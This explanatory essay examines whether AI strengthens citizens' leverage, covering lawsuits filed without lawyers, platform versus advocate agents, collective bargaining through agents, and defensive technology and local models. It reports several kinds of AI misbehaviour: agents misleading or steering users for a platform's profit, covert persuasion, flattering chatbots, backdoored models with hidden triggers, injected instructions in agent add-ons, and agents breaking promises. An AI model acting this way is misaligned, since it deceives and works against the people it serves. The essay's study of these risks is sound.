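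Self-represented people also send the courts more paperwork. Every motion, reply and order becomes an entry in the case's docket, the court's running record. In the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases produced 158% more entries in their first 180 days than before AI. Most of that increase came from a rise in the number of cases, but entries per case also rose, from 16.9 to 23.3.

Shah and Levy checked for AI use by running a detector on 1,600 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019–2022 and 18% of those from early 2026. Lawyers wrote some of these complaints, so the 18% figure doesn't show how many self-represented people use AI.

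Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se*, a separate study of about 2.8 million federal cases, found almost the same increase. The share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.33% before ChatGPT's release to 16.94% afterwards. AI writing may be even more common in state courts, which handle nearly all US cases. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of it in more than a third of the civil lawsuits filed in two California counties in 2026, excluding debt collection cases.

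Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that Shah and Levy can't prove AI caused the increase. Household debt was growing, and people in financial trouble end up in court without lawyers. The Trump administration also cut back agencies that used to sue on people's behalf. The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division lost an estimated 70% of its attorneys. A worker whose employer discriminates against her may now sue by herself because no agency will sue for her. The response also questions the detector's reliability, since such tools can mistake the writing of non-native English speakers for AI text.

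Shah and Levy accept that they haven't shown cause and effect, because everyone got access to ChatGPT at once, which left no comparison group. But the rival explanations don't fit all of the evidence. Rising debt should have produced more self-represented defendants, since people who fall behind on their debts usually get sued, yet their number fell slightly while the number of self-represented plaintiffs nearly doubled. Donald Trump's return to office can't explain the earlier rise in the self-represented share, which had reached 14.5% by September 2024. And a detector that flagged one complaint in 800 before ChatGPT is unlikely to have flagged 18% by mistake. AI probably caused a good part of the increase, but nobody knows how much.

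The missing defendants matter for citizens' leverage. Most people who face eviction or debt collection didn't choose to go to court, and the federal figures don't show that AI is helping people like them. Stanford's law school is only now preparing to test ways of helping them.

### Why more lawsuits haven't meant more success

In Shah and Levy's data, self-represented people won less than 1% of the cases that ended within 180 days, both before and after AI. Judges dismissed 63% of these cases, up from 60%. Settlements rose from 20% to 23% of these cases, and clear losses fell from 19% to 13%.

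Cohen-Sasson compared complaints directly, using civil rights cases and a group of cases under other federal laws. He looked for three signs of AI writing: sentences of similar length, words common in AI writing, and an unusually varied vocabulary. The table covers complaints written after ChatGPT's release by people who didn't use a standard court form.

| | Signs of AI | Few signs of AI |
|---|---|---|
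| Typical number of legal citations per 1,000 words | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Plaintiff appears for the first time in the data | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Judge dismissed the case | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The complaints with signs of AI looked more professional but did worse. The difference in dismissals probably isn't due to chance, but the difference in wins could easily be, because only 47 of the AI-flagged cases reached a clear judgment. This doesn't prove that AI harmed anyone's case. The method mostly catches people who pasted in AI text, so someone who used a chatbot for research and then wrote her own complaint would count as not using it.

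One likely reason for the poor results is that AI helps most with finding precedents, the part of a complaint that matters least. A federal judge can dismiss a case if the complaint doesn't give enough facts to make the claim plausible. A chatbot can find ten precedents on age discrimination, but the worker has to tell it that her manager joked about her retirement a week before he fired her. A good lawyer would ask about such remarks, but a chatbot told only to write a complaint may not.

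Some AI-generated legal text is also wrong. *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (Lee, 2026) reports that mortgage companies face a wave of AI-generated lawsuits from people representing themselves, with arguments that courts have long rejected and invented citations.

When lawsuits get cheaper, people also bring weaker claims. Suppose 100 people used to sue and 10 of them won. AI makes suing easier, so another 60 people sue and 4 of them win. The success rate falls from 10% to under 9%, even though 14 people now win instead of 10. Cohen-Sasson adds that chatbots tend to agree with their users, which may persuade some people that a hopeless claim is strong.

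The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork* describes how this can go wrong. A man named Sauve, who was living in his car, used ChatGPT and Claude to refile a lawsuit a judge had already dismissed. His new complaint was neatly typed and came with 50 other filings. Judge Patrick Schiltz dismissed it in a 14-page ruling and ordered the court to shred anything else he sent. Schiltz called the trend "an existential threat to the federal courts".

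Other people have probably gained. The number of self-represented cases that settled within 180 days more than doubled, from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. Nobody has measured how much money these people received, but a settlement usually gets the plaintiff something. The poorest plaintiffs benefited less than others from easier access. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs who had their court fees waived fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. The number with a waiver still grew by roughly 30%, because there were so many more plaintiffs.

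These outcomes come from cases that ended by December 2025, so they are weak evidence about the much better AI of late 2026. More recent evidence is thin. Legal Theory Blog's *Brown on Agentic AI and Pro Se Federal Litigation* (2026) presents one defendant's own account of using a network of AI agents against the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. The agents helped him with research, drafting and preparing to question witnesses. The court still ruled partly for the regulator on whether he had broken the law, though it might have done so even if he had hired a lawyer.

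### When the other side has AI too

Landlords, employers and government agencies can also use AI. In federal cases where everyone had a lawyer, early docket entries per case rose 23%, which suggests that lawyers are using AI to write more. Georgetown Law points to evidence from state courts that companies use AI in debt collection, where a few firms bring most of the predatory lawsuits and hope the debtor won't respond.

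If both sides have AI, the outcome depends on the relative quality of their cases. Suppose a tenant's chance of winning equals her share of the two cases' combined quality. Before AI, her case scores 2 points and her landlord's scores 8, so her chance is 2 in 10.

| What AI does | Tenant's score | Landlord's score | Tenant's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because neither side has it | 2 | 8 | 20% |
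| Adds 10 points to each side | 12 | 18 | 40% |
| Triples each side's score | 6 | 24 | 20% |
| Doubles the tenant's score and quadruples the landlord's | 4 | 32 | 11% |

Equal access to AI advisers is most likely to narrow the gap where extra preparation soon stops helping. If the law says a landlord must return a deposit within 30 days, and he took 60, a brilliant legal team can't do much for him. Learning the rule helps the tenant more because the landlord's lawyers already knew it. Shah and Levy similarly reason that AI improves documents written by people without lawyers more than those written by lawyers, which were already adequate.

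The gap is likely to widen when results depend on money or experience. A company with 10,000 apartments could spend $500,000, or $50 per apartment, on adapting AI to the local courts by training it on thousands of past disputes and testing which arguments each judge accepts. A tenant with one dispute might use the same underlying model, but she can't spend $500,000 adapting it.

AI also changes how much it costs to respond to a lawsuit. If a company would have to pay $5,000 to answer a weak claim, it may offer the plaintiff $3,000 to drop it. Once the company can use AI to answer for $100, the plaintiff loses that leverage unless the claim is good. Companies are already adapting. In Law360's *First Steps For Companies Facing AI-Assisted Pro Se Suits*, lawyers advise them to control costs by assessing claims from people who use AI to represent themselves early and consistently.

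Public agencies may adapt more slowly. Shah and Levy warn that federal agencies could face a backlog of cases they can't process, because AI has made it cheaper to sue them but not to respond. People might have more leverage over a welfare office than over a bank for a while, but those with good claims would wait in the same queue as everyone else.

Judges are a bottleneck too. Only Congress can create more federal judgeships, and under the federal courts' current guidance, judges can't draft opinions with AI. Cases aren't taking longer yet, but if delays come, they will favor whichever side is better able to wait. An extra six months might help a family facing eviction but would hurt one without heating. Shah and Levy suggest letting judges use AI or sending simple cases to lower courts, perhaps even to a new court that sorts the simplest ones mostly with AI. Such a court would clear the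 queue, but it would also hand AI part of a job that gives people a check on the state.

### Whose side is the adviser on?

Kulveit and colleagues warn that the law may become too complex to use without AI. People would then depend heavily on their AI advisers, and a skilled adviser is dangerous if it works for someone else. Suppose a tenant asks about a rent increase, and her assistant comes from a housing website that earns its money from landlords. It might truthfully tell her that appeals are slow but leave out that most succeed.

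In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) distinguish platform agents, which serve the company that supplies them, from advocate agents, which act for the user alone. They expect companies such as Google, Meta and Amazon to build most of the first successful agents, because they already have the users and the data, and need to earn back what they have spent on AI. Newer firms such as OpenAI may want to become platforms too.

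A platform's agent could exploit people more effectively than today's websites do. An online store can already put its own products at the top of a search page, but a shopper can scroll down or look elsewhere. If an agent does all her shopping, she may never see the alternatives. The agent would also know her as well as a close friend does, and she would lose the benefit of that knowledge if she switched to a competitor. *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) adds that better models don't solve the problem, because a company that rewards its AI for raising revenue will get an AI that is better at raising revenue.

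An advocate agent could read websites for its user and pass on what she needs without the advertising and tracking. It could move her from one service to another, or bargain directly with a seller's agent. It would run on her own device or on rented computers that the platform can't see into.

Kapoor and colleagues think advocate agents need help from governments. Small companies would need good open-weight models and affordable computing power to build these agents. Regulators would have to stop platforms from blocking customers' own agents. Users would need some assurance that an agent is loyal, so they propose credentials showing who is responsible for it and what duty it owes its user. Independent clearinghouses would check transactions for fraud and collusion between agents.

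There are good reasons to doubt that advocate agents will win. Developers don't yet know how to guarantee that an AI agent is loyal to anyone. A company that starts out serving its users could later decide to earn money from advertisers. Earlier attempts to reduce the platforms' control of the internet also mostly failed. Kapoor and colleagues reply that agents have an advantage those attempts lacked, because they can work across rival services without the platforms' cooperation. But platforms will probably block outside agents if they can, so this advantage depends on regulators.

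People may also prefer a disloyal agent if it is more capable. Suppose a platform's agent finds $500 of savings on a household's bills but steers the household toward partners who overcharge it by $100. The household still gains $400, more than it would with a loyal agent that finds only $300. Loyalty matters more when the user's opponent is the platform or one of its customers, because a more capable disloyal agent could then do the user more damage.

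A biased adviser might also try to change its users' political views. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Two other groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups then had a single conversation in which AI openly tried to persuade them. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the open conversation moved it by 21.

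These results are reassuring about elections. Hackenburg and colleagues showed that AI can out-persuade experts in conversation, but a chatbot can't make its users debate politics. People probably don't discuss economic policy with chatbots very often, so a chatbot would have few chances to persuade them. A company with hundreds of millions of users could still affect the result of a close election if it moved votes by even 1 point, but the experiment measured opinions on one policy, not votes.

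The results are less reassuring about advice. People in the experiment already had a view on the policy, and the chatbot had to work against it. A tenant who asks whether to appeal her rent increase may have no view at all, and she is asking because she wants to be told what to do. Her situation may be closer to the open conversation than to the covert one, except that she doesn't know the adviser has an interest in what she decides. Velez and colleagues didn't test this kind of advice.

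## Can AI make it easier for people to organize and reach agreements?

A tenant with a good AI adviser still negotiates with her landlord alone. He may prefer losing one tenant to lowering the rent, but he can't afford to lose all of them. Optimists hope that AI will help people with a shared interest find one another, agree on demands and act together.

### Why large groups often fail to act

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that people often fail to act on an interest they share. Suppose 10,000 tenants would each save $200 a year if their city capped rents, and a campaign for the cap would cost $100,000. If each tenant paid $10, together they could save $2 million a year. But one tenant's $10 barely changes the campaign's chances, and if the campaign succeeds, she gets the lower rent whether she paid or not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* defines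 a free rider as someone who receives a benefit without contributing to its cost. If most tenants free ride, the campaign never starts. A company that owns all the apartments would lose the same $2 million a year and can't rely on anyone else to pay, so it has good reason to spend $100,000 to stop the cap.

AI could reduce the problem by making it easier to take part. An AI agent could find the other tenants whose rent went up, turn their complaints into a common demand, negotiate with the landlord's lawyers, and check every month whether the landlord has made the promised repairs. If joining takes five minutes instead of five evenings, loyalty to their neighbors may be enough to make tenants join.

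Agents could also manage conditional promises. Evicting one tenant for withholding rent is much easier than evicting 500, so each tenant could tell her agent to withhold her rent only if 499 others do the same. Nobody would have to fear acting alone, although some tenants would still hope that 500 others take the risk for them.

### Neighbors who bargain through agents

The economist Ronald Coase argued that a polluter and its neighbors could settle their conflict privately if bargaining were cheap and easy. It usually isn't, because of transaction costs, the time and money spent finding partners, bargaining with them and enforcing agreements. Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* argues that AI could remove most of these costs. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines everyone having an AI advocate agent. For example, a delivery truck's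 agent would check what residents of each street charge for diesel fumes when planning a route, then either pay this "clean air fee" or choose another street.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues make a similar argument about markets in *The Coasean Singularity?*. Much of the cost of using a market is human work, such as learning prices, negotiating terms and checking that the other side complies. An AI agent could do this work for very little money, and could keep many negotiations going for months without tiring. The paper treats the overall effect on people's welfare as an open question.

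Suppose a nightclub wants to stay open until 3 a.m. on Saturdays for a year. The 1,000 households nearby have a legal right to quiet after midnight, and each would accept $30 for a year of worse sleep.

| | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Club's extra profit | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Harm to the households | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Cost of bargaining | $25,000 ($25 of each household's time) | $1,000 ($1 per household) |
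| Gain left to share | None (a loss of $5,000) | $19,000 |

The two sides can make a worthwhile deal only with agents, which would let the club pay each household $40, cover the cost of bargaining and still keep $9,000.

One resident might hold out for $9,000 for herself. To prevent this, Krier proposes a bargaining club in which each resident privately states the least she would accept. Software combines the answers into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer with the same price for everyone. Krier argues that residents would have no reason to exaggerate their minimum, because doing so could make the deal fail without raising their own payment.

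Equal payments create another difficulty. Suppose a family with a newborn wouldn't accept less than $500. If every household must agree, the club would have to pay all of them $500, and the deal would fail. If a majority can accept for everyone, the family would lose sleep and get only $40. Making bargaining easier doesn't settle whether the neighbors have a right to accept that deal on the family's behalf.

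### Unequal starting points

The households got paid only because the law gave them a right to quiet. If the club had a right to make noise, the households would have to offer it more than $50,000 to close at midnight, and quiet is worth only $30,000 to them. The club would still stay open late, but the households would get nothing. Krier accepts that bargaining can't decide who starts with which right, and leaves that to existing law and democratic politics.

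Wealth also affects who ends up living with the noise. Households in a rich district might want $100 each to accept it, which is more than the club can pay. The club would then open in the poorer district, where people need the cash more but the noise disturbs their sleep just as much. Krier makes the same point about a poor farmer who sells a factory the right to pollute. He suggests that communities settle some questions by equal votes instead of payments, and that governments give poor people vouchers for agents. The vouchers would give them a skilled negotiator but no more money to negotiate with.

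Krier hopes that people can make up for some of this by acting together in large numbers. The AI agents of 10,000 residents could instantly form a coalition and name one price for letting a factory pollute more. But the factory has to pay only if the residents have a legal right to refuse the extra pollution and a court will enforce the deal. Krier insists that the state must keep this role, and concedes that nobody can enforce a contract against the state. He expects public records and automated audits to make breaking promises politically damaging for a government, but easy bargaining doesn't guarantee that.

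Enforcement also matters when AI agents make agreements with each other. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), pairs of AI agents crossed a board by paying with colored chips. On many boards, an agent needed the other's chips to finish. When promises weren't binding, the agents failed to keep 32% of them on average, and the worst model failed to keep 94%, sometimes because an agent had run out of chips. When a program enforced contracts about which squares each agent would pay for, the pair's combined score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

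On boards where one agent could finish alone and the other couldn't, these contracts raised the weaker agent's score by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger one's. Such contracts might help people with little bargaining power, but Wyse and colleagues suggest that the stronger agents may have failed to see how to exploit their position. Under another type of contract, in which the agents traded points, stronger agents that made take-it-or-leave-it offers came out 7.4 points ahead on average. The models tested were also much less capable than the best ones of late 2026, which may be better at exploiting an advantage.

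### When each side gains by defecting

Some agreements fail even when negotiating takes no time or money. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models competing firms that replace workers with AI. The workers are also customers, so each layoff reduces how much all the firms can sell.

Suppose there are ten equal firms. Replacing a worker saves a firm $35,000 a year but costs the ten firms a combined $40,000 in sales. The firm that replaces the worker bears only a tenth of that loss, $4,000, so it gains $31,000. Each firm therefore gains by replacing a worker, regardless of what the others do. But if all ten do it, each saves $35,000 and loses $40,000, leaving it $5,000 worse off than if none had.

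Even if the ten firms agreed to stop, each would still gain by breaking the agreement. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that rivals can't easily see how much a firm has automated, and that automation is hard to reverse once a firm has paid for it. Workers' agents couldn't solve the problem either. They could bargain for severance pay, which would make layoffs more expensive and preserve some of the spending, but most of the remaining loss would still fall on other firms. The paper's solution is a tax on each automated task. In this example, a tax of $36,000 per job would make a firm bear the whole loss it causes.

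The model leaves out much of the economy, and it concerns profits more than citizens' power. AI auditors may also weaken one of its assumptions by making it easier to see who is breaking an agreement. The basic problem still applies to citizens' coalitions, such as towns that agree on what to demand from data center developers. AI would help the towns coordinate, but it would also help a developer find the town most willing to break the agreement.

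### Can AI help people agree on what to demand?

A group also has to decide what it wants. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that Google DeepMind researchers presented in a 2024 study. Members of a small group each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One AI model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predicted rankings as votes to pick a winner. The members then criticized the winning statement, and the machine revised it. A round took about 15 minutes.

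The experiments ran in April and May 2023 with 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. That lead is modest, but the machine took seconds to produce a statement, while people took several minutes. Groups ended less divided than they began. The first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave minority views somewhat more weight.

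*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* recounts Volpe's objection that having a mediator optimize for agreement may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, which is for people to reason freely together. The agreement may also be too vague to give people leverage. For example, every tenant in a city could endorse "fair rents for all" without any landlord having to change anything.

More recently, *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) introduced a public website where AI agents handle most of the discussion for their users. Each user's agent interviews her, remembers her views, and then joins debates and ranks proposals while she is away. She can correct anything it did, and a weekly email shows her the action most likely to have misrepresented her. By May 2026, the site had hosted 140 debates with 159 agents.

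Agents wrote more similar opinions when they worked from memory than when they first interviewed their users on the topic. On a scale where 1 means identical, opinions in the same debate had an average similarity of 0.745 when written from memory and 0.649 when written after an interview. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory opened with the same words. Agents with longer notes on their users didn't write more distinctive opinions. Only 33 opinions came from interviews, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the AI's own views may replace those of the people it represents. Low and colleagues also found a trade-off between statements that agents recognized as their own and statements that a policymaker could act on.

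### From discussion to power

Governments already use AI to consult far more people than a town meeting can hold. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of the area around Bowling Green, Kentucky, submitted about 4,000 ideas for its future and cast more than a million votes on one another's ideas. Google's AI tools sorted the results, and well over half of the ideas had the support of at least 80% of those who voted on them. County leaders were free to ignore the results, however. Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, thinks that AI makes good dialogue possible among tens of thousands of people, but that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern it. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* warns that certain groups are much less willing to take part if AI mediates.

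A political party can use such discussions to win seats. The AI engineer Takahiro Anno founded Team Mirai in Japan in 2025. The party's chatbot explained its policies to voters and turned their suggestions into proposed changes to its manifesto. The party won one seat in the upper house that July and 11 of the 465 seats in the lower house in February 2026.

That is fast growth for a new party, but AI may not be the main reason. Team Mirai also stood out by opposing a cut in the consumption tax when nearly all its rivals promised one. Its seats give it little leverage for now, because the governing Liberal Democratic Party won more than two thirds of lower house seats and doesn't need Team Mirai's votes.

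Labor groups have tried chatbots too. In 2016, OUR Walmart, a group campaigning for better conditions at the retailer, launched WorkIt, an app that used IBM's Watson AI to answer employees' questions about company policy and their legal rights. Walmart told managers to discourage staff from downloading it. Today's models could do far more, such as drafting a grievance or comparing a pay offer with hundreds of other contracts. This would give organizers more time to talk to workers in person, which probably does more to win a union vote than quick answers do.

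### Cheap messages carry less weight

A councillor who gets 200 handwritten letters about a bus route learns that 200 people cared enough to spend part of an evening writing. Some of them will probably have the bus route in mind when they vote. If AI can write 20,000 letters overnight, she learns almost nothing from them, and the 200 sincere letters may go unread.

This happened to the US communications regulator even before modern chatbots. In 2017, it received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Shahidi and colleagues describe the same problem in hiring, where applicants can send customized cover letters with almost no effort and employers struggle to find the right person among them.

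They expect websites to respond by charging for messages or checking that each sender is a real person. A fee would give some indication of how much senders care, but it would silence poor people first. An identity check treats people more equally, but it can't show how much they care, and it could expose critics of an employer or a government. People who want to prove their commitment may therefore have to do things AI can't do for them, such as marching in the rain or giving up a day's pay.

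### Tools for stopping people from organizing

Employers can use technology against organizers. Reiber, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing*, studied 142 documents about union campaigns at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University. They found four tactics in all three cases:

- **Surveillance.** Amazon ranked its Whole Foods stores by their risk of unionizing, using data such as staff turnover and safety violations.
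- **Spacing.** Employers used cameras and scheduling software to keep workers apart or move union supporters to other stores.
- **Screaming.** Amazon sent anti-union messages to workers' own phones through the app it used to manage them.
- **Scabbing.** Amazon used its gig work app to replace striking workers, and Boston University's course software gave it access to strikers' teaching materials.

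When employers keep workers from talking at work, the workers may move to a group chat, where a manager can watch them. A union's AI agent could create a similar risk, because a record of who complained about what would be very useful to an employer.

Reiber and colleagues sympathize with unions and didn't seek out employers' side, and one of them helped organize the Boston University campaign. Most of the tools in their study were ordinary software, not advanced AI. The study can't show how many campaigns these tactics defeated. Workers at an Amazon warehouse in New York won their union election in 2022 despite these tactics, but they still had no contract when the paper appeared.

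Governments have stronger tools. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues matched thousands of reports of unrest in China with records of what local governments bought. After unrest, police bought more facial recognition AI. Because fewer people protest in the rain, the researchers could use the weather to test whether the AI reduced unrest. Good weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of this AI than in places that had bought less. This is fairly strong evidence that the technology suppresses protest, though it can't show whether people became more content or only more afraid.

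Governments may have an advantage over organizers even when both use equally good AI. An organizer has to reach thousands of people, some of whom will inform the police, while the police need to identify only the few dozen who hold the group together. AI organizing tools will therefore help citizens most where the law protects their privacy and their right to assemble.

### Does organizing help once a strike no longer hurts?

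Organizing multiplies the leverage that people already have, so it helps workers less as a company needs them less, and not at all if the company doesn't need them. Suppose a company has 10,000 workers and loses $300 a day for each one who strikes. If AI helps the union raise participation from 20% to 80%, a strike costs the company $2.4 million a day, up from $600,000. But if automation then cuts the loss to $30 per striker, a strike by every worker would cost only $300,000 a day, half as much as the 20% strike did before automation.

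AI could help most where people still control something essential but undercut one another, as the interchangeable suppliers do in Mohseni's bargaining model. Technicians at data centers across a country might use AI agents to compare pay, agree on terms and notice when someone breaks the agreement. They would have to organize before machines could repair the servers.

Losing a job to AI doesn't reduce the value of a person's vote. An unemployed tenant's vote counts as much as a surgeon's, and 2,000 organized tenants can decide a council election that would otherwise be won by 500 votes. The voters who blocked data centers in November 2026 didn't need to work for the developers to stop them. If AI makes such campaigns cheaper, citizens could gain political leverage even as they lose leverage at work, as long as officials count the votes and courts enforce the results.

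Organizing can't replace that enforcement. If a government ignored an election and used machines as police, 10 million people with excellent AI agents could agree within a minute that it had wronged them and still have no way to stop it. They would have a much better chance if they organized while the government still needed human police, who can refuse orders.

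## Can technology be designed to protect citizens without concentrating power?

Organizers are safer when a government can't easily read their messages or shut down their tools. Laws can forbid both, but a government can ignore or repeal them. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants technology to provide some of the protection. He calls his strategy d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" mainly for defensive and decentralized.

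Buterin's *My techno-optimism* (2023) introduced the strategy in response to the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto celebrating technology and markets. Buterin agrees that technology has done enormous good, citing the rise in life expectancy over the past century. But he thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that companies pursuing profit won't automatically build what keeps people safe.

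### Why easy defense helps democracy

A technology favors defense if protecting something with it takes fewer resources than attacking it. A phone can encrypt a message in a fraction of a second, while a spy without the key might need centuries to read it. Buterin argues in *d/acc* (2025) that free and democratic societies do best when defense is easy. When attack is easy, he expects people to fight until the strongest group rules, or to accept a protector who then stays in charge permanently.

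Defense can also concentrate power. A medieval castle protected its lord from both rival armies and angry peasants. Buterin prefers the example of democratic Switzerland and looks for protection that ordinary people can own or check for themselves.

| Area | Danger | What Buterin would speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | A natural or engineered pandemic | Air filters, virus monitoring in wastewater, cheap tests, open-source vaccines |
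| Cyber | Break-ins by hackers or AI | Encryption, software with mathematically proven properties, "sandboxes" that limit what a program can touch |
| Physical | Loss of essential supplies | Solar panels and batteries that don't depend on a central grid |
| Informational | Deception and manipulation | Community Notes, which lets users of X add corrections to posts, and markets where people bet on future events |

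Buterin imagines a new virus in 2042 that fades within two months, even though many people take few precautions. For example, suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and filtered air halves that to 1.5. If 60% of infected people then test themselves, stay home and infect nobody, the average falls to 0.6 and the outbreak shrinks without the government having to track anyone's movements.

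### Between unlimited speed and central control

Buterin opposes speeding up all technology, because attackers would get new tools along with everyone else. He also opposes putting a central authority in charge of safety, because the authority may itself be dangerous or wrong. He notes that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. He argues that a general slowdown would delay medical and economic progress and let whoever cheated get ahead. His readers may be more willing to wait, since respondents on three platforms overwhelmingly preferred a ten-year delay to a monopoly when he asked in 2023 what to do about a technology too dangerous for general use.

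Critics in AI safety told Buterin that superintelligence might arrive before the defenses did. He found this the most convincing objection to his first essay and suggested two ways to gain time. Courts could make people pay for harm they cause with AI. They could even hold the owners of hijacked computers liable, which would give owners a reason to secure their machines. If that weren't enough, governments could require data center chips to stop working unless three international bodies all signed a weekly permit. The world could then cut its computing power by 90–99% for a year or two.

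One permit would cover every industrial chip, which would make it hard for a government to exempt its own army. But any of the three bodies could stop most of the world's AI by refusing to sign, and could demand favors in return for signing. Buterin calls both measures temporary, because he expects that within about five years a laptop will be able to do what only a supercomputer can do now.

In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Buterin extends his case against central control to AI companies with good intentions. He is replying to *Against SURA* (2026), in which the blogger Scott Alexander defends a backup plan in case the world can't agree on a pause. Safety-minded companies would stay ahead of careless ones, stop just before AI became dangerously powerful, and use their lead to make it safe. Buterin argues that this amounts to the same thing as openly racing to dominate, since in both cases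 the people in the lead trust themselves to use their position well.

Buterin borrows Alexander's idea of an asymmetric weapon, which works better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Honest debate is one, because true claims have better evidence behind them, but a lead in AI helps anyone who has it. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), Buterin warns that if several companies each regard themselves as the safe one, they will see one another's progress as a threat. He would rather combine open models with widely shared defenses, cryptographic checks and international oversight. Alexander could fairly answer that none of these would stop a reckless company that was about to build something uncontrollable. Buterin claims only medium confidence in his view.

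### Avert, diffuse, democratize

Drago and Laine build on d/acc in their program against the intelligence curse. They want to avert catastrophes, diffuse AI widely and democratize institutions. If a terrorist could use AI to start a pandemic, few voters would tolerate powerful AI on every laptop, so better defenses have to come first. Wide diffusion would then keep more people useful and stop a few firms from owning everything. Stronger institutions would protect people whose work still lost its value.

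Drago and Laine fear both a large AI-enabled attack and what governments would do after it. They expect governments to respond by putting AI under a single authority. If AI did most of the work, that authority would also control the economy, and nobody would be strong enough to make it step down after the emergency. A measure meant to prevent an AI takeover could therefore let a few officials seize power themselves. Drago and Laine compare this with the Soviet Union, where Marxists expected a temporary dictatorship to fade away, but Stalin used its powers.

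This is a good argument against giving anyone open-ended authority over AI. It is weaker against narrow controls, some of which Drago and Laine themselves support. For example, they would require companies that make custom DNA to check who their customers are. That rule gives the state some information about laboratories but doesn't require it to inspect everyone's computer.

To diffuse AI, they favor tools that help people work rather than agents that replace them, and models that a small business can adapt to its own knowledge. They would also ban AI systems from owning property or sitting on company boards. To democratize institutions, they propose limits on campaign money and stricter anti-corruption laws. They also propose faster courts and legislatures, because otherwise a president with AI advisers could act before anyone had time to object.

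The program needs time. Drago and Laine accept that people won't stay economically useful forever, but in 2025 they counted on having at least a few years. Extrapolating from past trends, they expected AI to take almost seven years to reliably complete tasks that take a person a month. The AI Futures Project now thinks AI will probably match the best human AI researchers in 2027, which could leave too little time to build the defenses, let alone reform the courts.

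### Why citizens might want their own model

When someone uses a chatbot through a company's website, the company can close her account, give her conversations to the police, or change the model overnight so that it discourages her from joining a strike. If she runs an open-weight model on her own computer, nobody can cut off her access remotely or read her questions on a company's servers. The model also stays as it was when she downloaded it, so nobody can quietly change whose interests it serves.

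A model that never changes may still have been trained from the start to work against its users. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026), Buterin warns that developers could train a model to act in their interests whenever a hidden trigger appears. Most publish the model's parameters but not how they trained it, so outsiders would struggle to find such a backdoor.

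Other people can also turn a loyal agent against its user by hiding instructions in a web page or an email. Security researchers whom Buterin quotes found malicious instructions in roughly 15% of the add-ons they had seen for OpenClaw, a popular agent program. Buterin lets his own AI access only a few folders, and it can't message other people without his approval.

### What people can run at home

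The best closed models have been about six months ahead of the best open ones for several years, according to *Open Questions On Open Weights*. Six months is a long time when AI is improving quickly. If open models were exactly six months behind on the Remote Labor Index, a company's closed model could complete about 41% of the freelance projects and a citizen's open model only about 16%.

The gap is wider for models that fit on a personal computer, because the best open models are far too big for a laptop. Buterin tried two smaller ones, with 35 billion and 122 billion parameters. The table shows how many tokens, or pieces of words, each produced per second. He finds anything below 50 annoyingly slow.

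| Computer | Memory for the model | 35 billion parameters | 122 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop with an Nvidia 5090 graphics chip | 24 GB | 90 | Can't run it |
| Laptop with an AMD Ryzen AI Max Pro chip | 128 GB | 51 | 18 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark, a small desktop machine | 128 GB | 60 | 22 |

The first laptop doesn't have enough memory to run the larger model. A common form of compression stores each parameter in half a byte, so the smaller model needs 17.5 gigabytes and the larger one needs 61.

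Buterin considers AI that runs on a laptop good enough for transcribing, translating and summarizing. His smaller model also wrote a flashcard program on its first attempt. But it failed at a difficult piece of cryptographic code that Claude, a closed model, got right immediately, and it gave the walking distance from Paris to Rome and back as 312.5 kilometers instead of 2,768. A tenant could safely use such a model to organize her notes on her landlord, but she shouldn't rely on its legal advice when she could lose her home. Newer small models are probably better, but the large ones have improved too.

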